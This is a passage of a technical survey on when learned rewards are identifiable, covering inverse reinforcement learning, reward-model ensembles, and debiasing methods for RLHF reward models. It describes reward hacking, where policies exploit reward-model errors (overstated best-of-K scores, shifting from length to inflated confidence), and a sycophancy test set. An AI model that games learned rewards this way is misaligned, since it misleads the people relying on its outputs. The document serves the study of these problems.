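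Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit, and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. The result of this calculation is also an upper bound on the actual loss, because the true reward is in the set. Unlike the earlier yes-or-no test for tolerable ambiguity, it gives the size of the possible harm.

In one example, a person attaches unknown values to balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how much this person prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. After six demonstrations and comparisons, the difference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02 across the rewards that still fit the feedback. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An algorithm that picked one fitting reward arbitrarily could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39, so the robust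 estimate was off by 0.19. But because the range includes zero, the feedback hadn't established which policy the person preferred.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm for this kind of problem has guarantees for finite data, but it works with reward tables. The tables that fit the feedback form a convex set, so gradient methods can find the two ends of the range. The neural network weight settings that fit a dataset don't form a convex set. An ensemble samples only a few of these settings, and if all five members give quality and length equal weight, as in the earlier example, taking the minimum of their rewards is no more conservative than using any one of them.

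In another respect, taking the minimum for each response is too cautious. One member may give the lowest score to a policy's medical answers and another to its legal answers. Taking the minimum then treats both low scores as correct, even if no single member gives both. Lazzati and Metelli's rule avoids this by evaluating each choice under one reward at a time.

### When disagreement is a useful warning

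Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can reveal. Suppose $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error in their mean score, and the expected disagreement between them, are

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

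As the correlation between the models' errors rises, the error variance of the ensemble mean grows and the disagreement between models shrinks. With five models and $\sigma = 1$, independent errors give an error variance of 0.2 and a disagreement of 0.8. At a correlation of 0.9, the error variance is 0.92 and the disagreement is only 0.08, so the ensemble looks ten times as certain but is much less accurate. Adding models doesn't solve this. At a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce error variance only as much as about 1.7 independent ones would, and no number of models can reduce it more than two independent ones would.

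Optimisation magnifies the difference between independent and correlated errors. If the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the ensemble overstates the true reward of the best of $K$ responses by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from a constant for each prompt. Here $v$ is the variance of the ensemble mean's error. For the best of 64 responses, this bound is 1.3 points with independent errors and 2.8 points with a correlation of 0.9.

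The scores alone can't reveal the error that all the models share. If the true reward of lists were 1 point higher and every model's error on lists were 1 point lower, all the scores would be the same. High scores for lists could therefore mean that the models overrate them or that lists really are that good. More scores from the same models can't settle this, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer or new human judgments.

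Afrin and Shihab's measurements on real models are limited but suggest the same thing. Four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error shared by all four. In a separate test on 120 school maths problems with checkable answers, ensembles of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models, and no other way of combining scores clearly did better than averaging them. The language model that wrote the answers was right only about 3% of the time, so these results may not carry over to stronger language models.

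Shared mistakes also limit voting among complete language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Disagreement is therefore most useful when the likely errors come from something that differs between the members, such as random initialisation, the fitting of noisy labels or separate pretraining. In Coste and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels, for example, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when a policy optimised the mean score, but only about 20% when the score included a variance penalty, and the policy optimised with the penalty was better. Even then, high disagreement doesn't prove that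 the combined score is wrong, because independent errors largely cancel in the mean. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work in which reward models' estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to their actual errors.

Agreement among the members of an ensemble is reassuring only if they could realistically have disagreed, which is doubtful when they share a base model, raters and training procedure. The policy's responses can provide a warning that the scores don't. A rise in lists from 8% to about 50% is visible without knowing the true reward. It shows that the reward models are now scoring responses quite unlike the ones people compared, although it doesn't show that the lists are bad.

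## Adding environments, experts and comparisons

New data can remove a reward from the equivalence class only if that reward incorrectly predicts what the expert or rater does. More demonstrations from the same environment therefore won't help. The new data have to come from a situation where the remaining rewards make different predictions, such as an environment with different dynamics or a pair of responses in which the longer one is worse.

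### A second environment

In the two-state example, demonstrations from the original environment fit a reward shaped by any potential Φ. Suppose the same expert also acts in the altered environment, where going from A fails and leaves the agent in A. Those demonstrations fit a reward shaped by any potential Ψ, which can differ from Φ. A changed reward table fits both sets of demonstrations only if the change counts as shaping in both environments.

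| Entry | Shaping in the original environment | Shaping where going from A fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.1Φ(A) | −0.1Ψ(A) |
| Go from A | 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) | −0.1Ψ(A) |
| Stay in B | −0.1Φ(B) | −0.1Ψ(B) |
| Go from B | 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(B) | 0.9Ψ(A) − Ψ(B) |

The two columns must be equal. The rows for staying give Ψ = Φ, and the row for going from A then becomes 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) = −0.1Φ(A), so Φ(A) = Φ(B). The only change still possible is adding the same number to all four entries, which doesn't affect any decision.

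The expert's behaviour in the altered environment distinguishes the true reward from the shaped table. Both actions in A lead back to A there, so the choice between them depends only on their immediate rewards. A soft-optimal expert tries to go 27% of the time under the true reward and 99.97% of the time under the shaped table.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for maximum-causal-entropy experts whose reward depends only on the state and action. One expert's policy fits the reward

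$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

for any function $v$. Two experts with the same reward give two such formulas, and these must agree for every state and action. If the environments or discounts differ in the right way, only a constant remains free.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. With $k$ actions, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

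$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $T^i_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The left half of the matrix generates every shaping in the first environment, and the right half does the same for the second. Constants belong to both halves, so the rank can never reach the full $2|S|$. A rank of $2|S|-1$ means that the environments have no other shaping in common. In the two-state example, the rank is 3.

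A second expert with a different discount can be enough to recover the reward. If one expert in the original two-state environment has a discount of 0.9 and another has 0.5, the same algebra gives Φ(A) = Φ(B). In a 100-square gridworld, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward either by changing the discount or by raising the share of random movement from 20% to 40%.

Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many experts we observe. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't influence. A bonus of 5 on rainy days would change no decision in any environment, so we couldn't infer it from demonstrations. Rolland and colleagues prove this for every such exogenous variable, even if its behaviour differs between environments. In chatbot training, the prompt $x$ is such a variable, and the undetermined bonus is the constant $C(x)$.

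A developer may not need to identify the reward fully. If a third expert's behaviour would reveal nothing more about the reward, every reward that fits the first two experts can train an optimal policy in the third expert's environment. Rolland and colleagues prove this and test it in a gridworld with random wind, an exogenous variable. The reward was never fully identifiable there, but four experts facing different wind patterns gave enough information to act optimally under new ones.

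### When the environments are nearly the same

The rank condition is binary, and it can hold even when the second environment adds almost no information. Suppose going from A fails 1% of the time instead of always. The condition still holds, so unlimited data would rule out the shaped table. But a maximum-causal-entropy expert would go from A about 36% of the time under the true reward, and only about 1.2 percentage points more often under the shaped one. That gap would reach two standard errors only after roughly 6,000 visits to A.

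*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more extreme case. The experts get 1 point in the good state and 0 in the other. Their actions don't affect the next state in one environment and barely affect it in the other. The experts therefore act almost randomly, and a reward with the wrong sign fits both of them nearly perfectly. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to stay in the good state. An expert with the true reward stays 66% of the time, while an agent trained on the wrong-signed reward stays 36% of the time.

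To address this, they measure how different the environments are using principal angles. Each reward table is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and the shapings available in one environment form a flat subspace through the origin, like a line or a plane. The first principal angle between two such subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Constants lie in both subspaces, so the first angle is always zero. The second is zero exactly when the rank condition fails, and if it is small, some non-constant shaping in one environment is almost a shaping in the other.

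In the two-state example, the second angle is about 32 degrees if going from A always fails in the altered environment, and 0.19 degrees if it fails 1% of the time.

Now suppose each expert's behaviour is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a policy trained on that reward, in any environment with the same states and actions, loses at most

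$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

under the true reward. Here $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on how randomly the experts act, the discount and the range of possible rewards. With the other constants fixed, moving from 32 degrees to 0.19 degrees makes this bound about 27,000 times larger.

The bound is too loose to be a practical guarantee. Their explicit version for ordinary entropy includes the factor $|A|^{2+H}\exp(2RH/\tau)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, $R$ is the largest reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the preference for randomness. With two actions, a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9, and $R$ and $\tau$ both 1, that factor alone is about two trillion. They describe their results as worst-case conditions and leave open whether the constants can be improved.

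The second angle did predict transfer in their experiments. Two experts crossed a gridworld, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle, and the learned reward then worked better both in a south wind and in a windless world with relabelled actions.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers to environments close enough to the original. Skalse and Abate showed that some rewards in the class become badly wrong after even a tiny change in dynamics. The two results are compatible because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards. In the two-state example, a smaller change in dynamics requires a larger potential to make the wrong action look best, and the limit excludes the very large potentials that tiny changes require.

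### Choosing where to watch the expert

A developer who controls the environment can learn more from one well-chosen test than from many random ones. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities, and an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. The experimenter first runs knockout tournaments between states to find the best and worst ones. In each match, the agent can stay in one state or move to another, and its choice shows which it prefers. One experiment can include many matches.

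The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state and taking a gamble that ends in either the best or the worst state. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30%, the other state's reward lies 30% of the way from worst to best. Each answer halves the range of possible values, and the experimenter can test all the states at once. With $d$ states and a precision of $\varepsilon$, the number of experiments grows as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough.

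This recovers the reward up to a constant and a positive scale, since a perfectly optimal agent's choices don't reveal the scale.

Real experimenters have fewer options, and Amin and Singh also study one who can only build walls in a maze. They propose choosing the maze guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of remaining reward functions. In their 10-by-10 mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even for the best method that used observations from a single maze, the error on the worst square averaged more than 5.

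*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring rewards from noisy experts in a fixed list of environments. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, the algorithm estimates how much the expert's behaviour would change if each part of the reward changed slightly. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. These estimates are unreliable at first, so the algorithm starts by cycling through every environment.

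After this warm-up, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss in a new environment is at most about

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{N} + g_\perp B^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $d_U$ is the number of reward dimensions that the available environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ adjusts that number for noise in the demonstrations. The second term is the part that more demonstrations can't remove. $B$ limits the size of the reward weights, and $g_\perp$ measures how much the new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the available ones reveal.

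Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each algorithm received 100 demonstrations and then acted in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss, averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly different" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between every pair of training environments, while in the "unevenly different" sets, some pairs were much more alike than others.

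| How the algorithm chose environments | Evenly different set | Unevenly different set |
|---|---|---|
| One environment throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |

In sets where the environments all differed from one another by similar amounts, nearly all of the benefit came from using several environments, and choosing them actively added little. Active choice mattered more in sets where some environments were nearly identical, because cycling through the list wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates.

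The largest saving came in a set of 100 random mazes, where active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match the result that cycling reached with 100. But this version skips the warm-up that the proof requires, so the fivefold saving has no guarantee. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The algorithm often chose mazes that had no solution. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that the squares it can reach are all worth the same. A successful demonstration would show this less directly.

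### Transferring a reward from one environment

A developer may have expert demonstrations from one environment but only non-expert data from the one where the system will operate. The usual approach first estimates the reward and then trains a policy on it, so any error in the estimate carries over into the policy's training. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, May 2026) proposes solving both steps together. Its minimax method searches for value functions that satisfy the equations of both environments, and uses a second set of functions to find where those equations fail. The joint solution cancels the leading effect of the error from the first step.

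They tested it in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment combinations, after altering how the simulated patients' conditions changed over time. With 2,500 expert episodes from the original simulator and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the altered one, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in the states' estimated values to 6.7, from 83.4 with the two-step method. The resulting policy's shortfall from the best policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, because the two-step method had misjudged how good its chosen treatments were but had still chosen treatments nearly as good as the joint method's.

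Hao and colleagues' method picks one reward from the equivalence class without narrowing the class. It treats the reward for giving no treatment as known, just as GenPQR does with the reward for its anchor action. If that assumption is wrong, both methods converge on the same wrong reward.

### Training neural networks to disagree

The rank condition and principal angles apply to reward tables. For neural networks, a developer first has to find which candidate reward functions fit the data. Retraining with new seeds is a poor way to do this, because the retrained networks often assign the same rewards even where the data allow different ones.

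*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains the candidates to differ. One network has several output heads, and every head must predict the training labels correctly. The network also receives unlabelled examples from the setting where it will operate, and a penalty on mutual information pushes the heads' predictions on these examples towards statistical independence. Rewarding disagreement alone would work less well, because a head could reverse another head's answers while using the same feature. People then label a few examples on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right.

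One test used bird photos in which every training picture showed a waterbird against water or a landbird against land, so a network could learn to recognise either the bird or the background. The unlabelled pictures included the missing combinations. With two heads, the method was 82.4% accurate on its worst group of pictures, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary two-member ensemble. Using the same few labels to choose the better member of that ensemble raised its accuracy to 36.0%, evidently because neither member had learned to ignore the background. With four labels, the method also did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

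It isn't always the best choice. On a set of celebrity photos where the unwanted correlation was only partial, it reached 55.0% on the worst group, while an established method reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% without them.

Two heads may also be too few. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) test their method on image collages with four separate features that each predict the label, and point out that a method with only two models can't find all four. They train a larger set of models and require each to respond to different changes in the input. They restrict those changes to ones found in natural images, because otherwise the models could differ only in how they respond to meaningless noise. They too need outside evidence to choose among the models.

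These experiments used classifiers, but the same idea could apply to reward models. In the earlier comparisons where quality and length always differed by the same amount, one head might score quality and another length. The developer would then look for pairs in which one response is 1 unit worse but 3 units longer, and ask raters to compare them. If raters care only about quality, ten such labels would typically favour the quality-only reward over the half-and-half one by about 100 to 1, or 4.6 nats of evidence. In the dataset where 1% of pairs broke the pattern, 1,000 comparisons provided only about 1.1 nats.

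### Choosing which behaviours to compare

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested active comparisons in six gridworld tasks with built-in spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. A successful agent walks to the goal and stops, so still water correlates with success in the training data. A reward model could learn to reward still water, and an agent trained with that model could then score well by standing still anywhere.

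Their method uses a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights. It picks the recorded behaviour whose rank would be most informative about those weights, then places it in an ordered list by requesting comparisons. Placing a behaviour in a list of 64 takes about six comparisons, but its position implies a preference between it and each of those 64.

On the task with lava to avoid, the average return was 17.7 with this method and 8.7 with ordinary preference learning, and on the simplest task it was 18.1 and 12.9. The differences came mainly from how often the reward model learned the wrong goal. However, each method had only five runs per task. Every method did badly on a task that required finding the right door. Choosing individual pairs by their expected information, without building an ordered list, was often no better than ordinary preference learning.

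With real raters, one mistaken comparison can put a behaviour in the wrong part of the ordered list and create dozens of wrong labels. Chen and colleagues kept the noise low and named sensitivity to noise as a limitation.

### Reaching the inputs that matter

All of these methods need situations where the candidates differ. To separate accuracy from citations, for example, a developer might have to write false answers with citations. Lee and colleagues needed unlabelled pictures in which the bird and the background didn't match.

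Under policy-induced shift, the most informative responses may appear only during optimisation. A developer could therefore alternate between optimising the policy a little and asking raters about new responses on which the heads disagree. This would still miss errors that all the heads share, including any they learned from the raters.

### When there isn't one stable reward

The identification theorems also assume that one reward explains all the data. Cao and colleagues prove that either no reward fits both experts or the reward that does is unique up to a constant. The two-state example shows that one reward can fit both experts perfectly even when their actual rewards differ.

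Suppose the expert's reward for going from A is −1 in the original environment but −3 in the altered one, where each attempt fails. The expert is indifferent to everything in B. A learner that assumes one shared reward will find a table that fits both sets of demonstrations perfectly:

| Entry | Reward in the original environment | Reward in the altered environment | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
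| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go from A | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Go from B | 0 | 0 | 2.22 |

The learner has mistaken the expert's change of attitude for an interest in B, and the fit is perfect, so it doesn't reveal the error. This can happen even if the expert's preferences stay the same. For example, a reward of −1 for a successful move and −3 for a failed attempt never changes, but it depends on the next state, and these theorems assume that the reward doesn't.

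Experts who are only slightly suboptimal for the shared reward do less damage. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues, extend their results to such experts with an extra error term. But developers who add comparisons often recruit new raters for a new subject, and those raters may have different preferences. If the first group likes long answers and the second doesn't, a model trained on both groups' choices will fit a single reward that may not describe either group.

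## Constraining which features the reward may use

When no available data can distinguish two rewards, a developer can still exclude one by assumption. In the earlier comparisons where quality and length always differed by the same amount, every reward $a \cdot \text{quality} + b \cdot \text{length}$ with $a + b = 1$ fits equally well. If the developer stops the network from using length, then $b = 0$, and only $a = 1$ fits the same comparisons.

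Those comparisons can't show whether the assumption is true. Suppose raters do value length a little, with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$. The constrained network still fits every comparison perfectly. But if one response is 1 unit worse in quality and 3 units longer than another, the raters' reward scores it 0.2 points higher, while the constrained reward scores it 1 point lower.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

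Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a constraint like this to remove potential shaping from rewards learned from demonstrations. Shaping adds an amount that depends on the next state, and therefore usually on the action, so a reward that depends only on the current state can't include it. In the two-state environment, a state-only reward must add the same amount for staying in A as for going to B. That forces $\Phi(A) = \Phi(B)$, so shaping can add only a harmless constant.

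Their algorithm, AIRL, trains a discriminator to tell the expert's steps from those of a policy, while the policy learns to imitate the expert well enough to fool it. The discriminator has the form

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the learned reward and $h$ is a second network that absorbs any shaping. Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so $f = \log \pi$. If the transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant. The developer keeps only $g$.

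In one test, an agent learned to walk around a wall to a goal, and the researchers then moved the wall. State-only AIRL was the only method that reliably produced a reward that led a new agent to the goal. The other methods' rewards favoured the old route, which was now blocked. In another test, the researchers learned a reward from a four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. The other methods' policies didn't move forward at all.

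The transfer theorem requires every pair of states to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. This condition is enough when transitions are deterministic, but not when they are random. Suppose both actions in the two-state environment lead to A or B with equal probability. The states are linked, but the expert's choices don't affect which state comes next, so they provide no evidence of which state the expert prefers.

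Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that the condition is too weak. They average the transition probabilities over the expert's policy to get a matrix $\mathbf{P}$, and require $\operatorname{rank}(\mathbf{P} - I) = |S| - 1$. But the example above passes this test too, because every entry of $\mathbf{P}$ is 0.5 and $\mathbf{P} - I$ has rank 1. Averaging removes the differences between actions, which identify the reward. For a soft-optimal expert, the condition that works is that only constant potentials have the same expected next value under every action in each state.

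Zhang and colleagues also show that a wrong model of the expert can distort a state-only reward. If the algorithm gives its own policy a bonus for randomness but the expert had no such bonus, the recovered reward gains a term that depends on the original environment's dynamics.

A state-only reward can't penalise actions, for example for the effort of moving. On the HalfCheetah running task, with no change of environment, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for a version whose reward also depended on the actions. Sometimes this problem is visible in the data, as in the original two-state environment, where no state-only reward fits the expert's behaviour.

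In single-turn chatbot training, the state is the prompt, so a state-only reward would give every response to a given prompt the same score. The constraint therefore has to apply to features of the response.

### Separating spurious features from the rest

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hidden variables generate each text through an invertible function. The researchers also observe a proxy $S$ for the unwanted attribute, such as response length. They call the hidden variables that depend on $S$ "spurious" and the largest set that is independent of $S$ "non-spurious". The non-spurious variables may influence the spurious ones.

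By their first theorem, a model with this structure recovers the non-spurious variables up to an invertible transformation if it exactly matches the joint distribution of text and $S$ and one further assumption holds. The recovered variables may be mixed with each other, but not with the spurious ones. This is enough for a reward model, which can learn to undo the mixing. The nonlinear ICA theorems guarantee that each variable is recovered separately, but they require many more values of the auxiliary variable. Ng and colleagues say that two values of $S$ can be enough for their result.

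The further assumption is that $S$ affects the spurious variables richly enough that any event that depends on them has different probabilities under at least two values of $S$.

This is much harder to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose $S$ records whether a prompt asks for a short or a long answer. Length is normally distributed with variance 1, its mean is 0 for short requests and 1 for long ones, and it is independent of accuracy. Both kinds of request are equally likely to produce a length within 1 unit of the midpoint, 0.5. That event depends on length but has the same probability under both values of $S$, so the assumption fails. The conclusion fails as well, because the feature

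$$\text{accuracy} + (\text{length} - 0.5)^2$$

is independent of $S$. A model could fit the data perfectly while treating this mixture as non-spurious.

With continuous variables and only two values of $S$, such an event always exists, because one can combine outcomes that are more likely under one value with outcomes that are more likely under the other until the differences cancel. The theorem also can't apply literally to text, since there are only countably many possible texts and an invertible function can't map a continuous range of hidden values onto them.

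### Using several labellers instead

The second theorem, which needs no stand-in, assumes that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of hidden features plus noise, with zero weight on the features the labeller ignores. One labeller might care about accuracy, clarity and length, and another about accuracy, clarity and flattery. The theorem recovers the features every labeller uses, here accuracy and clarity, again up to an invertible transformation.

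With $n$ hidden features, the texts must vary in all $n$ dimensions, and so must the labellers' weights, which takes at least $n$ labellers. Labellers who use the same features mustn't all follow a fixed rule, such as giving accuracy exactly twice the weight of clarity. The distribution of a labeller's noisy ratings must also determine the underlying reward, as it does with Gaussian noise. The proof then limits the learner to the true number of features that each labeller uses and the true number that all of them share. A developer wouldn't normally know either number.

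The shared features are the right ones only if every labeller uses every non-spurious feature and no spurious feature is used by all of them. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by every labeller is indistinguishable from a real preference. If every labeller favours long answers even slightly, length counts as a shared feature. It also counts if half the labellers like long answers and half like short ones, because the theorem depends only on whether a weight is zero. Their experiments do not test this theorem.

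### How well the method works

The practical method has two stages and uses an observed $S$. The first trains a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses each text $T$ into a few numbers $\hat Z$ and a decoder tries to reconstruct the text from them. The loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log p(T \mid \hat Z)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\hat Z \mid T)\,\|\,p(\hat Z \mid S)\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{HSIC}(\hat Z_C, S)].$$

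The first term measures reconstruction error. The second keeps the encoder's output $q$ close to a learned distribution in which only the spurious part of $\hat Z$ varies directly with $S$. The third uses HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, to penalise any remaining link between $S$ and the non-spurious part, $\hat Z_C$. The second stage trains an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model that takes only $\hat Z_C$ as input.

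In theory, the first two terms are enough if the model is flexible and has unlimited data, but Ng and colleagues found that the third helped in practice. On synthetic data with two values of $S$ and 20,000 samples for each, the true and recovered non-spurious variables predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83. They attribute the shortfall from 1 to limited data and the difficulty of optimising a VAE. An ambiguity like the one involving squared length could also lower the score. In either case, the theorem gives no guarantee for a VAE that hasn't reached the optimum.

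The text experiments used BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder, both small by current standards. One experiment tested sycophancy with questions in which the user suggests a correct or incorrect answer, and the preferred response was always the correct one. In the training data, the phrase "Yes, you are right." was added to the preferred response in 80% of prompts with a correct suggestion, and to the rejected response in 20% of prompts with an incorrect one. The test sets changed how well agreement predicted correctness. The other experiment used shoe reviews in which positive training examples were associated with colour and negative ones with size.

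They compared the method with causal reward modelling (CRM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. CRM adds an invariance penalty to an ordinary reward model to discourage it from treating responses differently according to the spurious attribute. The penalty is based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across the test sets, averaged over eight runs.

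| Method | Sycophancy | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |
| CRM | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary reward model | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The invariance penalty helped a little, and separating the features first helped more. Ng and colleagues tried five penalty strengths for CRM and used the best one for each test. On the sycophancy test, the strongest penalty worked best, so an even stronger one might have done better.

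Another of their experiments suggests that removing the spurious features accounted for only a small part of the accuracy gain on shoe reviews. A reward model that used all of the VAE's features had a worst-case accuracy of 55%, so removing the spurious ones added only 5 of the 29 points gained over the ordinary reward model. But it clearly lowered a measure of reliance on the colour and size concepts, from 0.42 to 0.15.

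### Features that people value can depend on the bias

In the sycophancy data, the definition of "non-spurious" excludes correctness. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, responses with the added phrase are correct 80% of the time and those without it 40%. Correctness therefore depends on $S$, so a representation fully independent of $S$ would have to leave out correctness. The method did better than chance, so it must have kept some information about correctness, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

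Invariance penalties can have the same problem. Suppose 70% of long answers and 30% of short ones are correct. A perfect reward for correctness gives long answers higher scores on average, so penalizing any difference between the two groups' scores pushes the network away from that reward. Comparing only long and short answers that are equally correct would avoid this, but someone would first have to label which answers are correct.

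Counterfactual data augmentation instead adds examples in which only the spurious attribute changes. In the quality–length example, a developer could pad an answer without changing its quality and label the two versions a tie. A difference in length alone must then leave the reward unchanged, so $b = 0$ and $a = 1$. The assumption is now in the label, which is wrong if raters would prefer the padded answer. Crome (Srivastava et al., 2025) uses counterfactual examples to train a reward model to distinguish better content from a mere change of style.

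A related method pairs a prompt's own response with one written for a different prompt, and always labels the mismatched response worse. Its guarantee depends on that labelling rule and on an assumed causal diagram, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The added pairs mainly teach the network to reward relevance, so it still has to learn from the original comparisons which of two relevant answers is better.

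### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Constraining one feature leaves a policy free to exploit the others. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a leading open reward model, subtracting $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran four seeds for each of three values of $\lambda$.

| Measure | No penalty | $\lambda = 8$ |
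|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a test that measured only that accuracy and length would have shown a success. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

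The paper describes this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Shorter answers alone might also explain it. Hedges use tokens, so the penalty encourages a policy to drop them even if the reward model's score doesn't depend on confidence, and a shorter answer leaves less room for reasoning towards the correct result. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The formal version starts with a fixed set of audit responses. The reward model's reliance on feature $\phi_i$ is the coefficient $g_i$ of that feature in the best linear approximation to its scores on the set. The correction is

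$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

The reliance is now zero on the audit set by construction. But a policy trained on $r'$ writes different responses, and the reliance there depends on how the features correlate in those responses.

In a variant of the paper's example, the true reward is accuracy, and the learned reward is length plus confidence plus accuracy. In the starting policy, each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. With $\beta = 1$, optimising a weighted sum of the features shifts their means by the covariance matrix times the weights. Optimising the full learned reward therefore gives a mean confidence of 1 plus the correlation between length and confidence, and a mean accuracy of 1 plus the correlation between length and accuracy. Removing length from the reward makes both means exactly 1.

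| Length–confidence correlation | Length–accuracy correlation | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit responses are the same in all four rows. This gives the paper's impossibility theorem, that no score computed from them can distinguish the outcomes, even if the developer knows the true reward of every audit response.

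The paper's definition of substitution includes any change in another spurious feature, which is broader than the name suggests. In the original version of the example, length and confidence are correlated at +0.5, so the correction makes the policy less confident. The definition counts this as a side effect, although many developers would welcome it.

A second theorem shows that developers can identify the outcome by measuring the true reward and every spurious feature on the policies before and after the correction. This result follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, developers have neither the true reward nor a complete list of spurious features.

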